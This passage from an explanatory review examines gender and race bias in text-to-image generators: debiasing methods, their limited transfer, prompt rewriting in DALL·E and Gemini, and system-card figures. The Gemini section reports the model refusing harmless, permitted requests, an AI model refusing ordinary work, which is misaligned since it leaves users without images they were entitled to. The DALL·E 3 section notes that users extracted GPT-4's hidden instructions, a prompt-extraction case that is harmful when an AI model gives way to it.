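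Each batch comes from a single prompt, so the loss acts on each group's share of the images for that prompt. A surplus of women among nurses therefore can't make up for a shortage among plumbers.

Two further losses help preserve the pictures' content and realism. One penalises differences between each picture and the one the original model makes from the same noise. The penalty is mild for faces that have to change and heavy for pictures that already have the right gender. The other loss keeps generated faces close to real ones.

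The training program also has to calculate how a change to the network's weights would change a finished picture. The model makes that picture in about 20 steps, and the output of each step is the input of the next. An exact calculation therefore multiplies many derivatives together, and the product becomes huge and erratic for the earliest, noisiest steps. In a trial run, 1,000 rounds of exact training achieved nothing. *Adjusted direct fine-tuning* treats the input of every step as fixed and gives all steps equal weight:

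$$\left(\frac{dz_0}{d\theta}\right)_{\text{adjusted}}=-\sum_{t}\frac{\partial \epsilon^{(t)}}{\partial\theta}$$

Here $z_0$ is the finished image in compressed form, $\theta$ denotes the weights, and $\epsilon^{(t)}$ is the noise estimate at step $t$. The result is no longer the true derivative, but training with it works.

In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues retrained only the text encoder, which took about 48 hours on eight A100 GPUs. Retraining the image network instead gave similar scores but sometimes damaged skin texture. It also produced some faces that the classifier labelled as one gender and the lead author saw as the other.

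### From unseen occupations to real users' prompts

The *gender gap* in the table is the percentage-point difference between the shares of men and women for each prompt, averaged over all prompts. A gap of 67 corresponds to a split of about 84 to 16. The race score averages the difference in share between every pair of four groups: Asian, Black, Indian, and a combined group of white, Middle Eastern and Latino people. Its maximum is 50, when everyone belongs to one group. The figures are for a model that Shen and colleagues debiased for gender and race together.

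| Test prompts | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unseen occupations, same template as in training | 67 → 16 | 42 → 9 |
| The same occupations, two people per picture | 46 → 26 | 45 → 14 |
| The same occupations, three people per picture | 48 → 26 | 44 → 16 |
| 40 captions from the web that mention an occupation | 60 → 32 | 39 → 30 |

(The paper prints the first gender figure for the captions as 1.60 on a scale that ends at 1, evidently a misprint for 0.60.)

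Debiasing carries over almost completely to occupations not used in training, such as senators, fence erectors and cosmetologists. With 60 pictures per occupation, even a perfectly balanced model would show a gender gap of about 10 points by chance, so a gap of 16 points is close to the best possible.

For the captions, however, the gender gap fell by about half and the race gap by only a quarter. A race gap of 30 means that 70% of the people still belong to one group, down from 84%, if the other three groups share the remainder equally. Both gaps did shrink, but Shen and colleagues somewhat overstate the change when they describe the effect as generalising to these prompts.

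Results also varied a lot from caption to caption. For "A chef in a white coat leans on a table", the gender gap fell from 84 to 3 points. For "English writer and essayist" it fell from 86 to 37, and for "portrait of a flamenco dancer" only from 76 to 59.

The correction seems to depend more on how closely a prompt's wording matches the training prompts than on how closely the picture resembles the training pictures. Pictures of two and three people look different from the training pictures, yet the race gap fell nearly as far for them as for single portraits. Their prompts keep most of the training template's words ("A photo of the faces of two …, two people"), whereas a caption such as "bartender at willard intercontinental makes mint julep" keeps none of them.

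Shen and colleagues tested the debiased model on 19 real users' prompts from a public collection. Most were of little use for testing fairness, because their subjects were things like a squirrel in the style of the Mona Lisa or a dinosaur in New York. They were mainly a check that the model still worked. It did, although some cartoons were noisier and Snoop Dogg was less recognisable.

One prompt was "A beautiful painting of woman" in a named artist's style. The debiased model generated more Asian women than the original, but not more Black or Indian women, and Shen and colleagues concluded that generalization is "somewhat limited". The comparison used 36 pictures from each model for this single prompt. The 40 captions are much better evidence for the same conclusion.

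Debiasing also does not carry over from one attribute to another. When Shen and colleagues trained only on gender, the race gap rose slightly, from 42 to 44. When they trained only on race, the gender gap rose from 67 to 74. Training on both reduced the share of people over 39 from 20% to 15%, although they had set no target for age.

They then added an age target of 25% older people for every occupation. The original model's average of 20% was fairly close to this only because its skews offset each other. It drew senators exclusively as old people and most other workers as young. After training, the average was 25%, and the standard deviation across occupations had fallen from 26 percentage points to 9.

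### Adding other kinds of prompt

As a remedy, Shen and colleagues propose training on a wider range of prompts. They trained the model on a mix of four kinds and tested it on new examples of each.

| Kind of prompt | Training prompts | Test prompts | Gender gap | Race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations in the template | 1,000 | 50 | 67 → 23 | 42 → 10 |
| Sports ("a person playing …") | 250 | 50 | 56 → 37 | 38 → 11 |
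| Occupations with a style or context | 150 | 19 | 41 → 31 | 37 → 19 |
| Descriptions of a person | 40 | 10 | 37 → 18 | 36 → 13 |

The remedy works for race, since the race gap fell by about half or more for every kind of prompt. The evidence for gender is less convincing, because the gap for sports fell by only a third despite 250 training examples, while with 40 examples the gap for descriptions of a person halved.

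Broader debiasing also left a larger gender gap for plain occupations, at 23 points instead of 16, and the model drew more faces that mixed male and female features.

Each of the four test sets has a counterpart in the training data, so the experiment shows that a developer can extend the correction to sports by training on sports. The experiment didn't test whether a model trained on all four kinds of prompts would do better on a fifth kind, such as "a successful person".

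### Methods that depend on a list

Fair Diffusion, which Friedrich and colleagues proposed in 2023, needs no retraining. A lookup table holds the concepts that need correction. When a prompt contains one of them, the program picks a gender at random and adds a term $\gamma$ to the usual noise estimate:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon(z)+s_g\big(\epsilon(z,c_p)-\epsilon(z)\big)+\gamma(z,c_e,s_e)$$

The new term steers the picture towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. Here $c_e$ represents the encoded phrases, and $s_e$ sets the strength and direction of the steering. The other terms are ordinary guidance, where $z$ is the noisy picture, $c_p$ is the encoded prompt and $s_g$ is the guidance strength.

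Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing and instructing text-to-image generation models on fairness*, tested this on 150 occupations with 250 pictures each. They counted a share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. The median share fell inside that range both for occupations that had leaned male and for those that had leaned female, though some individual occupations stayed outside. Chance explains some of these exceptions, since about one occupation in five would miss such a narrow range even if every picture were equally likely to show a woman or a man. "Dishwasher" failed because the word also names a machine.

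The test applied the correction to every occupation, so it did not measure how often a running service would recognise a concept that needs correcting. A concept missing from the table gets no correction. Friedrich and colleagues suggest filling in the table beforehand with concepts known to be skewed, and leave automatic detection to future work. The table also needs an exception for prompts such as "a female firefighter", because otherwise the program would steer half of those pictures towards men.

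With the coin toss, nobody has to measure a concept's skew before correcting it, and adding a concept takes one new entry.

Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, instead changed the model itself, without training. In each denoising step, the image network reads the prompt through two tables of weights. Suppose $W$ is one of them and $c$ is the encoded word "doctor". An edit replaces $W$ so that $Wc$ comes out at a new value $v^*$, which leans further towards women. An earlier method, TIME, did this while keeping $W$ as close as possible to the old weights, with a constant $\lambda$ for how strongly to resist change. For a single edit, its formula implies that the output for any other word $c'$ becomes

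$$Wc'=W^{\text{old}}c'+\frac{c\cdot c'}{c\cdot c+\lambda}\,\big(v^*-W^{\text{old}}c\big).$$

The second term is the side effect. Every word whose encoding overlaps with that of "doctor" moves in the same direction, in proportion to the overlap. If "nurse" overlaps with "doctor", an edit that adds women doctors also adds women nurses, which worsens the skew among nurses.

Unified Concept Editing limits this damage with two lists, $E$ for concepts to edit and $P$ for concepts to preserve:

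$$\min_W \sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2$$

The program generates test pictures for each profession, adjusts the professions that are off target and measures again. Once a profession is within 5 points of its target, it moves to a preserve list so that later edits don't change it. For 35 professions, the average gender gap fell from 67 to 22 points. TIME reduced the gap to 44 points, or to 31 with a preserve list added.

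Gandikota and colleagues had edited those 35 professions. Shen and colleagues applied the same method to the method's own list of professions, then tested the model on their 50 occupations, most of which weren't on that list. The gap fell only from 67 to 59, so very little of the debiasing carried over. The test also used a different template from the edits, so either the new occupations or the new wording could be the reason.

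This is partly a consequence of the design. The overlap between words that lets an edit for one profession disturb another could also carry a correction to unlisted professions. But a useful correction for plumbers pushes towards women and one for nurses pushes towards men, so the side effects of many edits on an unlisted profession may largely cancel out.

### A correction computed for each prompt

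*A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (Lian, Hu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the list by calculating a new correction for every prompt. For "a photo of a doctor", a language model writes several male and several female versions, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a man doctor". The method averages the encodings of each set and uses the difference between the two averages as the gender direction for that prompt. It then shrinks the component of the original prompt's encoding that lies along this direction.

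Removing the gender part entirely would also change the prompt's meaning the most, so Lian and colleagues remove only some of it. They choose the amount so that the fraction of the gender part that remains equals the loss of meaning, measured as a fraction of the loss that full removal would cause. When the gender part is small, their formula keeps about 38% of it.

The method was tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 34 occupations, using prompts of the form "a photo of a …". The published scores can be compared with the earlier ones once they are converted to the same scale. The studies used different occupations, labelling tools and model versions, so only large differences between the scores mean much.

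| Method | Test | Gender gap |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | 50 occupations absent from training | 67 → 16 |
| Gandikota and colleagues | 35 professions that the method edited | 67 → 22 |
| The same method, tested by Shen and colleagues | 50 occupations, most of them not edited | 67 → 59 |
| Lian and colleagues | 34 occupations, no training | 68 → 56 |

A gap of 56 points still means a split of 78 to 22. The method did better on the five most skewed occupations, where human labellers found that the gap fell from 83 to 41. Three other methods scored about the same overall, including one that removes the gender part completely. Making a prompt's encoding equally similar to "male doctor" and "female doctor" evidently doesn't produce equal numbers of men and women. Shen and colleagues also changed only the text side, but they adjusted it until the finished pictures were balanced.

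In principle, the method works for any prompt, but in image generation Lian and colleagues tested it only for gender and only on their 34 occupations. They did not test race, longer captions or descriptions such as "a poor person".

They did check whether the model still follows a prompt that specifies a gender. This matters because the program applies the same correction to "a photo of a male doctor" as to "a photo of a doctor", which weakens the word "male". Labellers examined 500 pictures from the five prompts with the poorest match between text and image. The original model drew the requested gender in 75.4% of them and the closed-form method in 74.6%. Two methods that remove gender more aggressively drew it in only 53% and 57%, little better than if they had ignored the requested gender.

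But each of these prompts named the gender that the original model already favoured. Lian and colleagues chose such prompts deliberately, because debiased models often overcorrect and then struggle to draw a male doctor on request. They therefore did not test prompts that go against the original skew, such as "a female doctor" and "a male nurse". Shen and colleagues provide slightly more evidence, since their debiased model still drew only women for the prompt "painting of woman", but that prompt names no occupation. A fuller test would request both genders for every occupation and compare the error rates before and after debiasing.

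### Occupations combined with hats and briefcases

All of these methods treat the occupation as the source of the skew, but other words in a prompt can add to it. *How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, AAAI 2026) studied prompts such as "an assistant wearing a pink hat", using Stable Diffusion 1.5, 36 professions and 200 pictures per profession.

Small additions had large effects on gender skew. On a scale from 0 to 1, a scarf raised the skew for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, while a briefcase reduced it for secretaries. The colour of a hat also mattered. Black hats increased the skew for designers and blue ones for physicians, perhaps because surgeons wear blue caps. Green hats increased it for assistants and reduced it for farmers and guards. Kolli and colleagues found that the setting made little difference to the gender of nurses and mechanics, so what a person wears or carries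 may matter more than the setting.

To estimate such effects before generating anything, Li and colleagues define a *bias adherence score*. Let $c_m$ be the encoding of the occupation, $c_i$ that of another word in the prompt and $p_k$ the average encoding for gender $k$. Each word gets a weight

$$w_{i,k}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\cos(c_m,c_i)+\cos(p_k,c_i)}{\tau}\right),$$

which is large if the word is close both to the occupation and to that gender. The constant $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights differ. If $B_k$ is the fraction of the total weight that comes from words other than the occupation, the score is the larger of the two values of $|0.5-B_k|$.

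A high score means that either the occupation or its context dominates, which isn't the same as a skew towards men or women. If the occupation and the hat contributed equally to a strong male skew, the score could be zero. Li and colleagues use the score as a starting value for their proposed remedy.

They also tested three existing methods. SelfDisc edits concepts inside the image network, DGDebias steers a batch of pictures towards a target distribution, and FairQueue adds learned tokens to the prompt. Each cell of the table gives the gender skew for the occupation alone, then the skew with an object or a coloured object added to the prompt, where zero is an even split. The last column instead rates how well the pictures match the prompt, and higher is better.

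| | CEO | Mechanic | All professions | Match with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No debiasing | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.69 | 0.74 / 0.63 |
| SelfDisc | 0.17 / 0.37 | 0.09 / 0.42 | 0.62 / 0.61 | 0.61 / 0.58 |
| DGDebias | 0.04 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.68 / 0.73 | 0.64 / 0.62 |
| FairQueue | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.05 / 0.11 | 0.03 / 0.04 | 0.33 / 0.45 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 0.03 / 0.03 | 0.02 / 0.04 | 0.04 / 0.04 | 0.68 / 0.62 |

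The averages hardly support Li and colleagues' conclusion that existing methods fail when prompts combine an occupation with other things. SelfDisc and DGDebias barely reduced bias for the average profession even when the prompt didn't mention a hat, and FairQueue's pictures stayed balanced when it did. FairQueue's weakness is that its pictures often don't show the profession, and this was worse for prompts without the hat.

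Results for individual occupations are better evidence that a few extra words in a prompt can undo much of what a method achieved for the occupation alone. DGDebias almost eliminated the skew for CEOs, but adding an object to the prompt brought most of it back. SelfDisc succeeded with mechanics, but much of that gain disappeared with the longer prompt.

The remedy, *context bias control*, first removes the gender component from the encodings of selected words. With $s$ for the encoding of a gender, each word $c$ becomes

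$$c^*=c-\frac{\langle c,s\rangle}{\langle s,s\rangle}\,s.$$

The program saves the part it removed. During generation, it repeatedly checks whether the unfinished picture leans towards one gender and, if so, mixes in some of the removed part for the other gender. This kept the skew at 0.04 with or without added objects, and the pictures matched combined prompts almost as well as the original model's did. Without the bias adherence score as a starting value, the skew rose to 0.16.

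The result is sensitive to which words are treated. For the assistant in the pink hat, removing the female component from any one of the words "assistant", "pink" or "hat" barely changed the picture. Removing it from either the whole phrase "an assistant" or the whole phrase "a pink hat" produced a man. Removing it from both phrases produced a hat with nobody under it, probably because the encoding of "woman" also indicates that the picture contains a person.

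Li and colleagues tested only gender and only occupations, so their results don't show whether the method would help with race, or with a concept such as "a poor person" in a particular coat.

### Why the effect stops where it does

The simplest explanation for limited transfer is that the training prompts are too narrow. Shen and colleagues' results fit this well. Their debiasing still worked for new occupations in the training template, worked less well for captions with different wording, and extended to sports and descriptions of people once the training included them.

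In another experiment, Shen and colleagues left the whole model unchanged and trained only five artificial words to put in front of every prompt. This cut the gender gap for unseen occupations from 67 to 24 points, nearly as well as retraining the text encoder for gender alone, which cut it to 23. Five words can hardly contain a separate repair for each of 1,000 occupations, so there must be some correction that works for many occupations at once. Methods that edit one profession at a time don't find it. The poor result of Unified Concept Editing on unlisted occupations suggests that a model might store the link between gender and each occupation separately, so that every one needs its own repair, but that is hard to reconcile with the five-word result.

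A general correction can still fail if the words in a prompt interact. Gandikota and colleagues found that men made up 50% of Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" but 88% of those of "a successful person". They made up 48% for "a black person" and 96% for "a native american person". The prompt template can matter just as much. Shen and colleagues tried an older method that removes a gender direction from the prompt's encoding. It reduced the gender gap from 61 to 38 points for "A photo of a …" but raised it from 67 to 98 for "a photo of the face of a …, a person".

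Accounting for interactions between concepts multiplies the number of possible training prompts. For example, 1,000 occupations and seven hat colours give 7,000 combinations. A developer might not need to train on all of them, since training on 1,000 occupations was enough for 50 new ones, but nobody has established how many combinations would be enough.

Leaving one kind of prompt out of Shen and colleagues' training mixture would help separate these explanations. For example, a developer could train on occupations, captions and descriptions of people, then test on sports. If the race gap on sports prompts still fell from 38 points to about 11, varied training prompts would be enough for debiasing to carry over to new kinds of concept. If the gap stayed near 38, each new kind would need its own training examples.

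## Prompt rewriting in commercial products

A company that runs an image service can change who appears in the pictures without retraining its model by editing each prompt before the model receives it, for example by turning "a firefighter" into "a female firefighter". This can work even for prompts that no training list contains, provided the service can identify which prompts to change and what to add. OpenAI and Google have both tried to make their services show a wider range of people by default and have published accounts of the results.

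### DALL·E 2 in July 2022

OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced the first of these changes in July 2022. The change applied to prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as OpenAI's example, "firefighter". OpenAI said the technique worked at the system level but did not explain how.

The aim was for pictures of people to reflect the diversity of the world's population, which in effect sets the same target for every concept. For firefighters, this target implies that about half should be women, a far higher share than among actual firefighters.

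OpenAI's evidence was an internal evaluation in which users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the change. If that compares two probabilities, at most 8.3% of answers were positive before the change, since 12 times any larger share would exceed 100%. The share could have risen from 8% to 96% or from 1% to 12%. The announcement gives no results for individual prompts, so images of firefighters might have changed a great deal and images of nurses hardly at all. A batch of images that includes people of diverse backgrounds may also be far from balanced.

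The rule about unspecified race and gender doesn't seem to cover prompts that already name a gender or an ethnicity. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Demographic Stereotypes* (2023) describes outside tests with such prompts, for example a man of a given nationality with his house. The tests included DALL·E with OpenAI's safeguards, and Bianchi et al. (2023), who used such prompts, concluded that stereotypes persisted despite the safeguards. The rule could hardly have helped here, because the prompt already specifies a man from a particular country, and the stereotype may lie in how poor his house looks.

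### DALL·E 3 and the rewritten prompt

In ChatGPT, users described the image they wanted to GPT-4, a language model, which then wrote the prompt for DALL·E 3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), GPT-4 filled in details of vague requests, removed the names of public figures and gave specific attributes to the people described in the prompt.

In an early trial, the people in users' pictures were mostly white, young and female. OpenAI therefore tuned GPT-4's instructions so that it described people more diversely when a request did not specify their appearance. In one example from the card, GPT-4 expanded "A portrait of a veterinarian" into several different scenes and people.

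The trial produced a majority of women, but Leppälampi and colleagues later found only 12.5% women in their audit of occupations. The trial used an early version of the model, and its users also requested whatever they liked, while the audit covered only people at work. A developer who knew only the trial's overall share of women might have concluded that the model should generate more men, which would have made its pictures of most occupations even less balanced.

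OpenAI's main test of the rewriting examined the prompts rather than the finished images, checking whether GPT-4 added gender and race where it should and in what proportions. The scores are meaningful only relative to each other. The system scored 60.8 without tuned instructions and 64.0 with them. A second rewriting step with a specially trained GPT-3.5 raised the score to 77.1, but OpenAI left this step out of the launch version for reasons including speed and user experience. The released product therefore had about a fifth of the improvement of the best tested combination.

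The card acknowledges side effects of prompt rewriting. For a request about tiny potato kings, the rewritten prompt added a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman to the crowd. Adding the word "Japanese" to a description of an old man reading in a park changed the park as well as the man. In a concert scene, describing the guitarist as Asian also made the violinist look Asian, but describing the guitarist as African had no such effect. An edit meant for one attribute of one person can change other people and the setting, and the size of the effect depends on the word.

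Users soon extracted the instructions that GPT-4 received. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* reports a rule to specify gender and race in an unbiased way, especially in areas with traditional biases, such as professions. Different accounts got the same text, so GPT-4 had probably not invented it. In the forum thread *Why is Dalle3 API prompt re-write is overly focused on ethnicity?*, a developer posted a broader version that required a descent and a gender for each person in every image.

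The instructions also changed quickly. Popular AI (2026), in *ChatGPT image bias*, describes a version that Derek Leben obtained in December 2023, which contained a rule that GPT-4 should choose between ancestries with equal probability. Leben and a co-author reported that the rule had disappeared a month later. Leppälampi and colleagues made their pictures in March and April 2024, so they may have tested ChatGPT after OpenAI had weakened the rewriting. This would help explain why their result differs so much from that of Hammad and Sowah, who used the API. According to the system card, ChatGPT and the API can have different safeguards.

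### Gemini in February 2024

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people at the start of February 2024. Within three weeks, users were sharing historically impossible results. Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024) mentions Black Nazi soldiers, Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to draw white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on 22 February, according to Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation*. The next day, Google senior vice president Raghavan published the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

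Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, because its users come from all over the world and someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to have the same ethnicity. According to Raghavan, this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Separately, the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. In the post, Raghavan doesn't say whether the tuning affected the prompts, the model or both.

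The first fault is what happens when a service applies one target to every concept. Take the rule that Leben extracted from ChatGPT. With $K$ ancestries and equal probabilities, it aims for

$$p(a|c)=\frac{1}{K}\quad\text{for every concept } c.$$

Equal shares across five ancestries would give each one 20% of the football players, 20% of the dog walkers and 20% of the German soldiers of 1943. This is defensible for football players in general but wrong for the soldiers, because the concept itself largely determines what they looked like. A correct service has to detect that such a prompt needs a different target, and then apply one.

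Ordinary measures of diversity would not have revealed the problem. If one request in 200 were for such a historical group, getting all of those requests wrong would change any demographic group's overall share by at most half a percentage point. A score that rewards variety within each prompt would even have risen, because a mixed group of Vikings scores better than a uniform one.

Conditional fairness, as Cheng and colleagues define it, doesn't automatically prevent this either. An operator who listed "Viking" as a concept and required every ancestry to appear would be requiring the kind of pictures that caused the scandal. But the requirement applies only to concepts the operator chooses, so the operator can leave Vikings off the list.

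Over-refusal is a separate fault that can affect prompts that state exactly who should appear. Raghavan gives "a white veterinarian with a dog" and "a Black teacher in a classroom" as requests that Gemini should follow accurately. Audits that use only neutral prompts miss refusals of such requests. Audits that count finished pictures also miss refusals, because a refused request produces no picture. To measure over-refusal, an auditor would have to request each group for each concept and compare how often the service complies, much as Jin and colleagues did with prompts such as "a female lawyer".

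The remedies can also conflict. Google could have avoided most of the inaccurate images of soldiers by refusing every prompt that mentioned ethnicity or history, but that would have made the over-refusal worse. Its emergency measure was the extreme case, because it prevented inaccurate images of people by blocking all images of people.

### Representation results from 2024 and 2025

*Imagen 3* (2024), Google's technical report on the successor to Imagen 2, the model behind Gemini's pictures, includes a test of 140 professions with 100 images each. The test covers the models themselves rather than the finished app. A classifier labelled 30% of the faces from Imagen 2 as feminine, and 36% of those from Imagen 3. The share of people with the three lightest of ten skin tones fell from 71% to 59%, and the share with the two darkest rose from zero to 0.3%. Imagen 2's defaults therefore leaned towards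 men and light skin, which helps explain why Google tuned the app to show a range of people.

These totals cover all 140 professions. Google's report doesn't list the share of women for each profession, although 100 images per profession were enough to estimate it to within about 10 percentage points.

A second test used general prompts for people and counted how many gave images that all showed one group, such as only men. For gender, the share fell from 50% with Imagen 2 to 15% with Imagen 3. *Imagen 3* justifies this measure because a biased model can score well on a test set with equal numbers of female-leaning and male-leaning prompts. Ideogram's overall share was balanced because its female-leaning and male-leaning results offset each other, which a count of one-sided prompts would have shown.

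The report also says that testers checked whether images matched requests for historically defined groups, the kind of prompt that had gone wrong in Gemini. They found that the model behaved as users would expect, but the report gives no figures.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (March 2025) has the most detailed figures on representation. It compares DALL·E 3 with its replacement in ChatGPT, 4o image generation. The prompts ask for one person, such as "a doctor" or "a happy person", or for a group, such as three construction workers, and OpenAI ran each prompt 20 times. The entropy in the table is 0 if a prompt always gives the same gender and 1 for an even split. It equals one minus the *OpenBias* score for the same pictures.

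| | DALL·E 3 | 4o image generation |
|---|---|---|
| Men, prompts for one person | 86% | 79% |
| Men, prompts for groups | 61% | 56% |
| One-person prompts that gave both genders | 35% | 46% |
| Entropy for gender, one-person prompts | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| White people, prompts for one person | 90% | 67% |
| One-person prompts that gave more than one race | 52% | 85% |

The newer model did better on every measure, and most of the improvement was in race. But more than half of the prompts for an image of one person produced only men or only women in 20 attempts each.

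OpenAI doesn't give results for individual prompts, but its figures imply that these results differ widely. If 4o image generation had drawn women 21% of the time for every one-person prompt, about 99% of the prompts would have given both genders, and the entropy would have averaged about 0.7. The actual figures were 46% and 0.27, which is possible only if many prompts gave almost exclusively one gender while others gave a real mixture. The overall figure of 79% men could therefore be far from the chance of getting a man when the prompt asks for a doctor.

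Counting the prompts that produce images of both men and women is also a lenient test. A prompt passes even with nineteen men and one woman, so if a model drew women 5% of the time, 64% of its prompts would pass with 20 images each and over 99% would pass with 100. The rates that OpenAI and Google report are therefore comparable only if both companies generated the same number of images per prompt, and *Imagen 3* doesn't give that number for its general prompts.

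A separate test for what OpenAI calls ahistorical and unrealistic bias measured how often the people generated for requests such as "The founding fathers" had the expected attributes. DALL·E 3 scored 92% and 4o image generation 97%. The ideal here is no variation, whereas OpenAI wants more variation for "a doctor", so this is a crude form of concept-specific target. However, there are only two targets, and many concepts fall between them, such as a doctor in 1900, who would usually but not always be a man.

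OpenAI says its figures do not imply a single correct balance. It plans to add more diverse examples to the model's later training. Eventually, it wants people whose demographics the prompt doesn't specify to reflect the user's location, which would give the same prompt different targets in different countries.

### System cards in 2026

The newer documents are less informative about representation. Google's *Imagen 4 Model Card* (2025) reports that specialised teams evaluated the model but gives no results. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers the model known as Nano Banana Pro, has no demographic figures either. Nor does Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (June 2026), although it reports results for tasks as specific as editing pictures with doodles. Google has since launched further models, and *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image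 editing* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that the latest, Nano Banana 3, can make up to ten images at once.

OpenAI's system cards have changed in the same way. The *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) tests whether prompts designed to produce prohibited pictures succeed. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* breaks down similar results into nine categories, such as hate and violence, and marks which differences from the previous model are statistically significant. Neither card gives the share of women or of any ethnic group for neutral prompts, by concept or overall.

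This matters more as the software adds more to each request. Images 2.0 has a thinking mode that can search the web, reason about a basic prompt and turn it into a detailed picture. A user who types "a doctor" may now leave far more decisions to a language model than in 2023, but the card doesn't measure how those decisions affect the way people are depicted. The same mode can make several images from one prompt, so it could in principle plan a varied set rather than draw each person separately.

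### A diversity instruction in five models

In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of adding a request for diversity to prompts for pictures of CEOs, nurses, software engineers, teachers and athletes. Each of five models made ten pictures per occupation from a neutral prompt and ten from a prompt with explicit diversity instructions. People labelled the pictures. The table averages the published shares over the five occupations.

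| Model | Women, neutral → instructed | Distance from an even split (points), neutral → instructed |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 64% → 72% | 22 → 30 |
| Imagen 4 | 58% → 84% | 32 → 38 |
| FLUX.1 | 57% → 60% | 31 → 30 |
| SDXL Turbo | 40% → 78% | 50 → 36 |
| Grok-2 Image | 40% → 82% | 50 → 48 |

Across the five models, the instruction raised women's average share from 52% to 75%, but the average distance from an even split stayed at 37 points. The instruction mostly replaced male majorities with female ones. Grok-2's CEOs and software engineers went from all men to all women, while its nurses and teachers remained all women. Imagen 4's software engineers went from 0% to 90% women, and its nurses from 100% to 40%. In FLUX.1's pictures of CEOs, the share of women fell from 56% to 33%.

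With ten pictures per occupation, a perfectly balanced model would still land about 12 points from an even split on average by chance, so the smaller differences in the table mean little. A switch from ten men to ten women is much too large to be chance.

Such switches probably happen because a single picture of a CEO can't be diverse. A model that has to show diversity in one portrait can only avoid the stereotypical person, and if it does so every time, the alternative becomes the new default. The small ChatGPT experiment in Mind the Product had a similar result. A program that picks a gender at random for each picture, or keeps track of earlier pictures as the countdowns of Cheng and colleagues do, avoids this problem because it controls the whole series.

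Race changed just as abruptly in some cases. SDXL Turbo's nurses were all white with the neutral prompt and all Black with the instruction. With the neutral prompt, 60% to 100% of the people DALL·E 3 generated in every occupation were Asian, whereas OpenAI's own test found that 90% of the people in that model's single portraits were white. Raza and colleagues used the API, which rewrites prompts, so their "neutral" prompts were probably no longer neutral when they reached the image model. An auditor measuring the effect of an added instruction needs to record the prompt that the image model received.

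### Whose choice the picture shows

Many users object that rewriting ignores what they asked for, and Popular AI collected several of their complaints. A developer who asked DALL·E 3 for a girl named Kate making pizza with friends received a prompt that assigned each child an ethnicity, and asked whether ethnicity could be left unspecified. Someone making a storyboard with DALL·E 2 found that a character's ethnicity changed from picture to picture. A user of Adobe Firefly, another image generator, reported unwanted mixtures in historical illustrations despite explicit instructions.

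These are individual reports, but a large experiment that Popular AI cites supports the broader point that rewriting can work against users. When 1,891 participants wrote prompts to reproduce a target image, automatic rewriting removed 58% of DALL·E 3's advantage over DALL·E 2. The experiment covered rewriting in general, so it can't show how much of the loss came from added ethnicities or genders. Any added detail is also likely to hurt when the task is to copy a picture, but it may well help a user who has only a vague idea of what they want.

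The reply to this complaint is that an unmodified model also makes choices that users didn't request. *Imagen 3* notes that a generator has to fill in every detail that a prompt leaves open. Without modification, DALL·E 3 defaulted to young, white, female people for the trial's users, and presumably few of them had requested this.

Developers influence a model's default outputs before anyone types a prompt, so these outputs do not simply reflect the world or the web. Treating the unmodified model as neutral means accepting the results of the developers' earlier decisions. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filtering unsuitable images out of the training data created or strengthened demographic biases. OpenAI also says that women were overrepresented among the sexual images its filters removed, and that it made the filters less strict for DALL·E 3 partly to reduce the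 bias against generating women.

This reply is convincing for "a doctor", where the user has left the question open. It doesn't justify drawing a Black Nazi soldier, or changing a storyboard character halfway through when earlier pictures show how she looks. In those cases, not every race fits the request, even if the user doesn't mention race. OpenAI concedes that automatic rewriting can change a prompt's meaning and conflict with users' preferences.

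Even for open requests, the reply doesn't show that equal probabilities should replace the default. Few participants in the survey by Richter and colleagues wanted an even gender split. A service could instead rewrite prompts with different probabilities for each occupation, closer to what its users expect. Its critics might object less to the result, but the rewriting would override the model's default just as much.

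Users can judge an edit more easily when they can see it. In the forum thread about Kate's friends, one developer mainly wanted OpenAI to disclose the practice so that customers could decide whether to use the model. OpenAI's API now returns the rewritten text in a field called "revised_prompt", where a developer can find an added ethnicity and object to it. A skew in the model's weights can't be identified from a single request, so a customer has to generate many pictures of the same concept and count how often each group appears.
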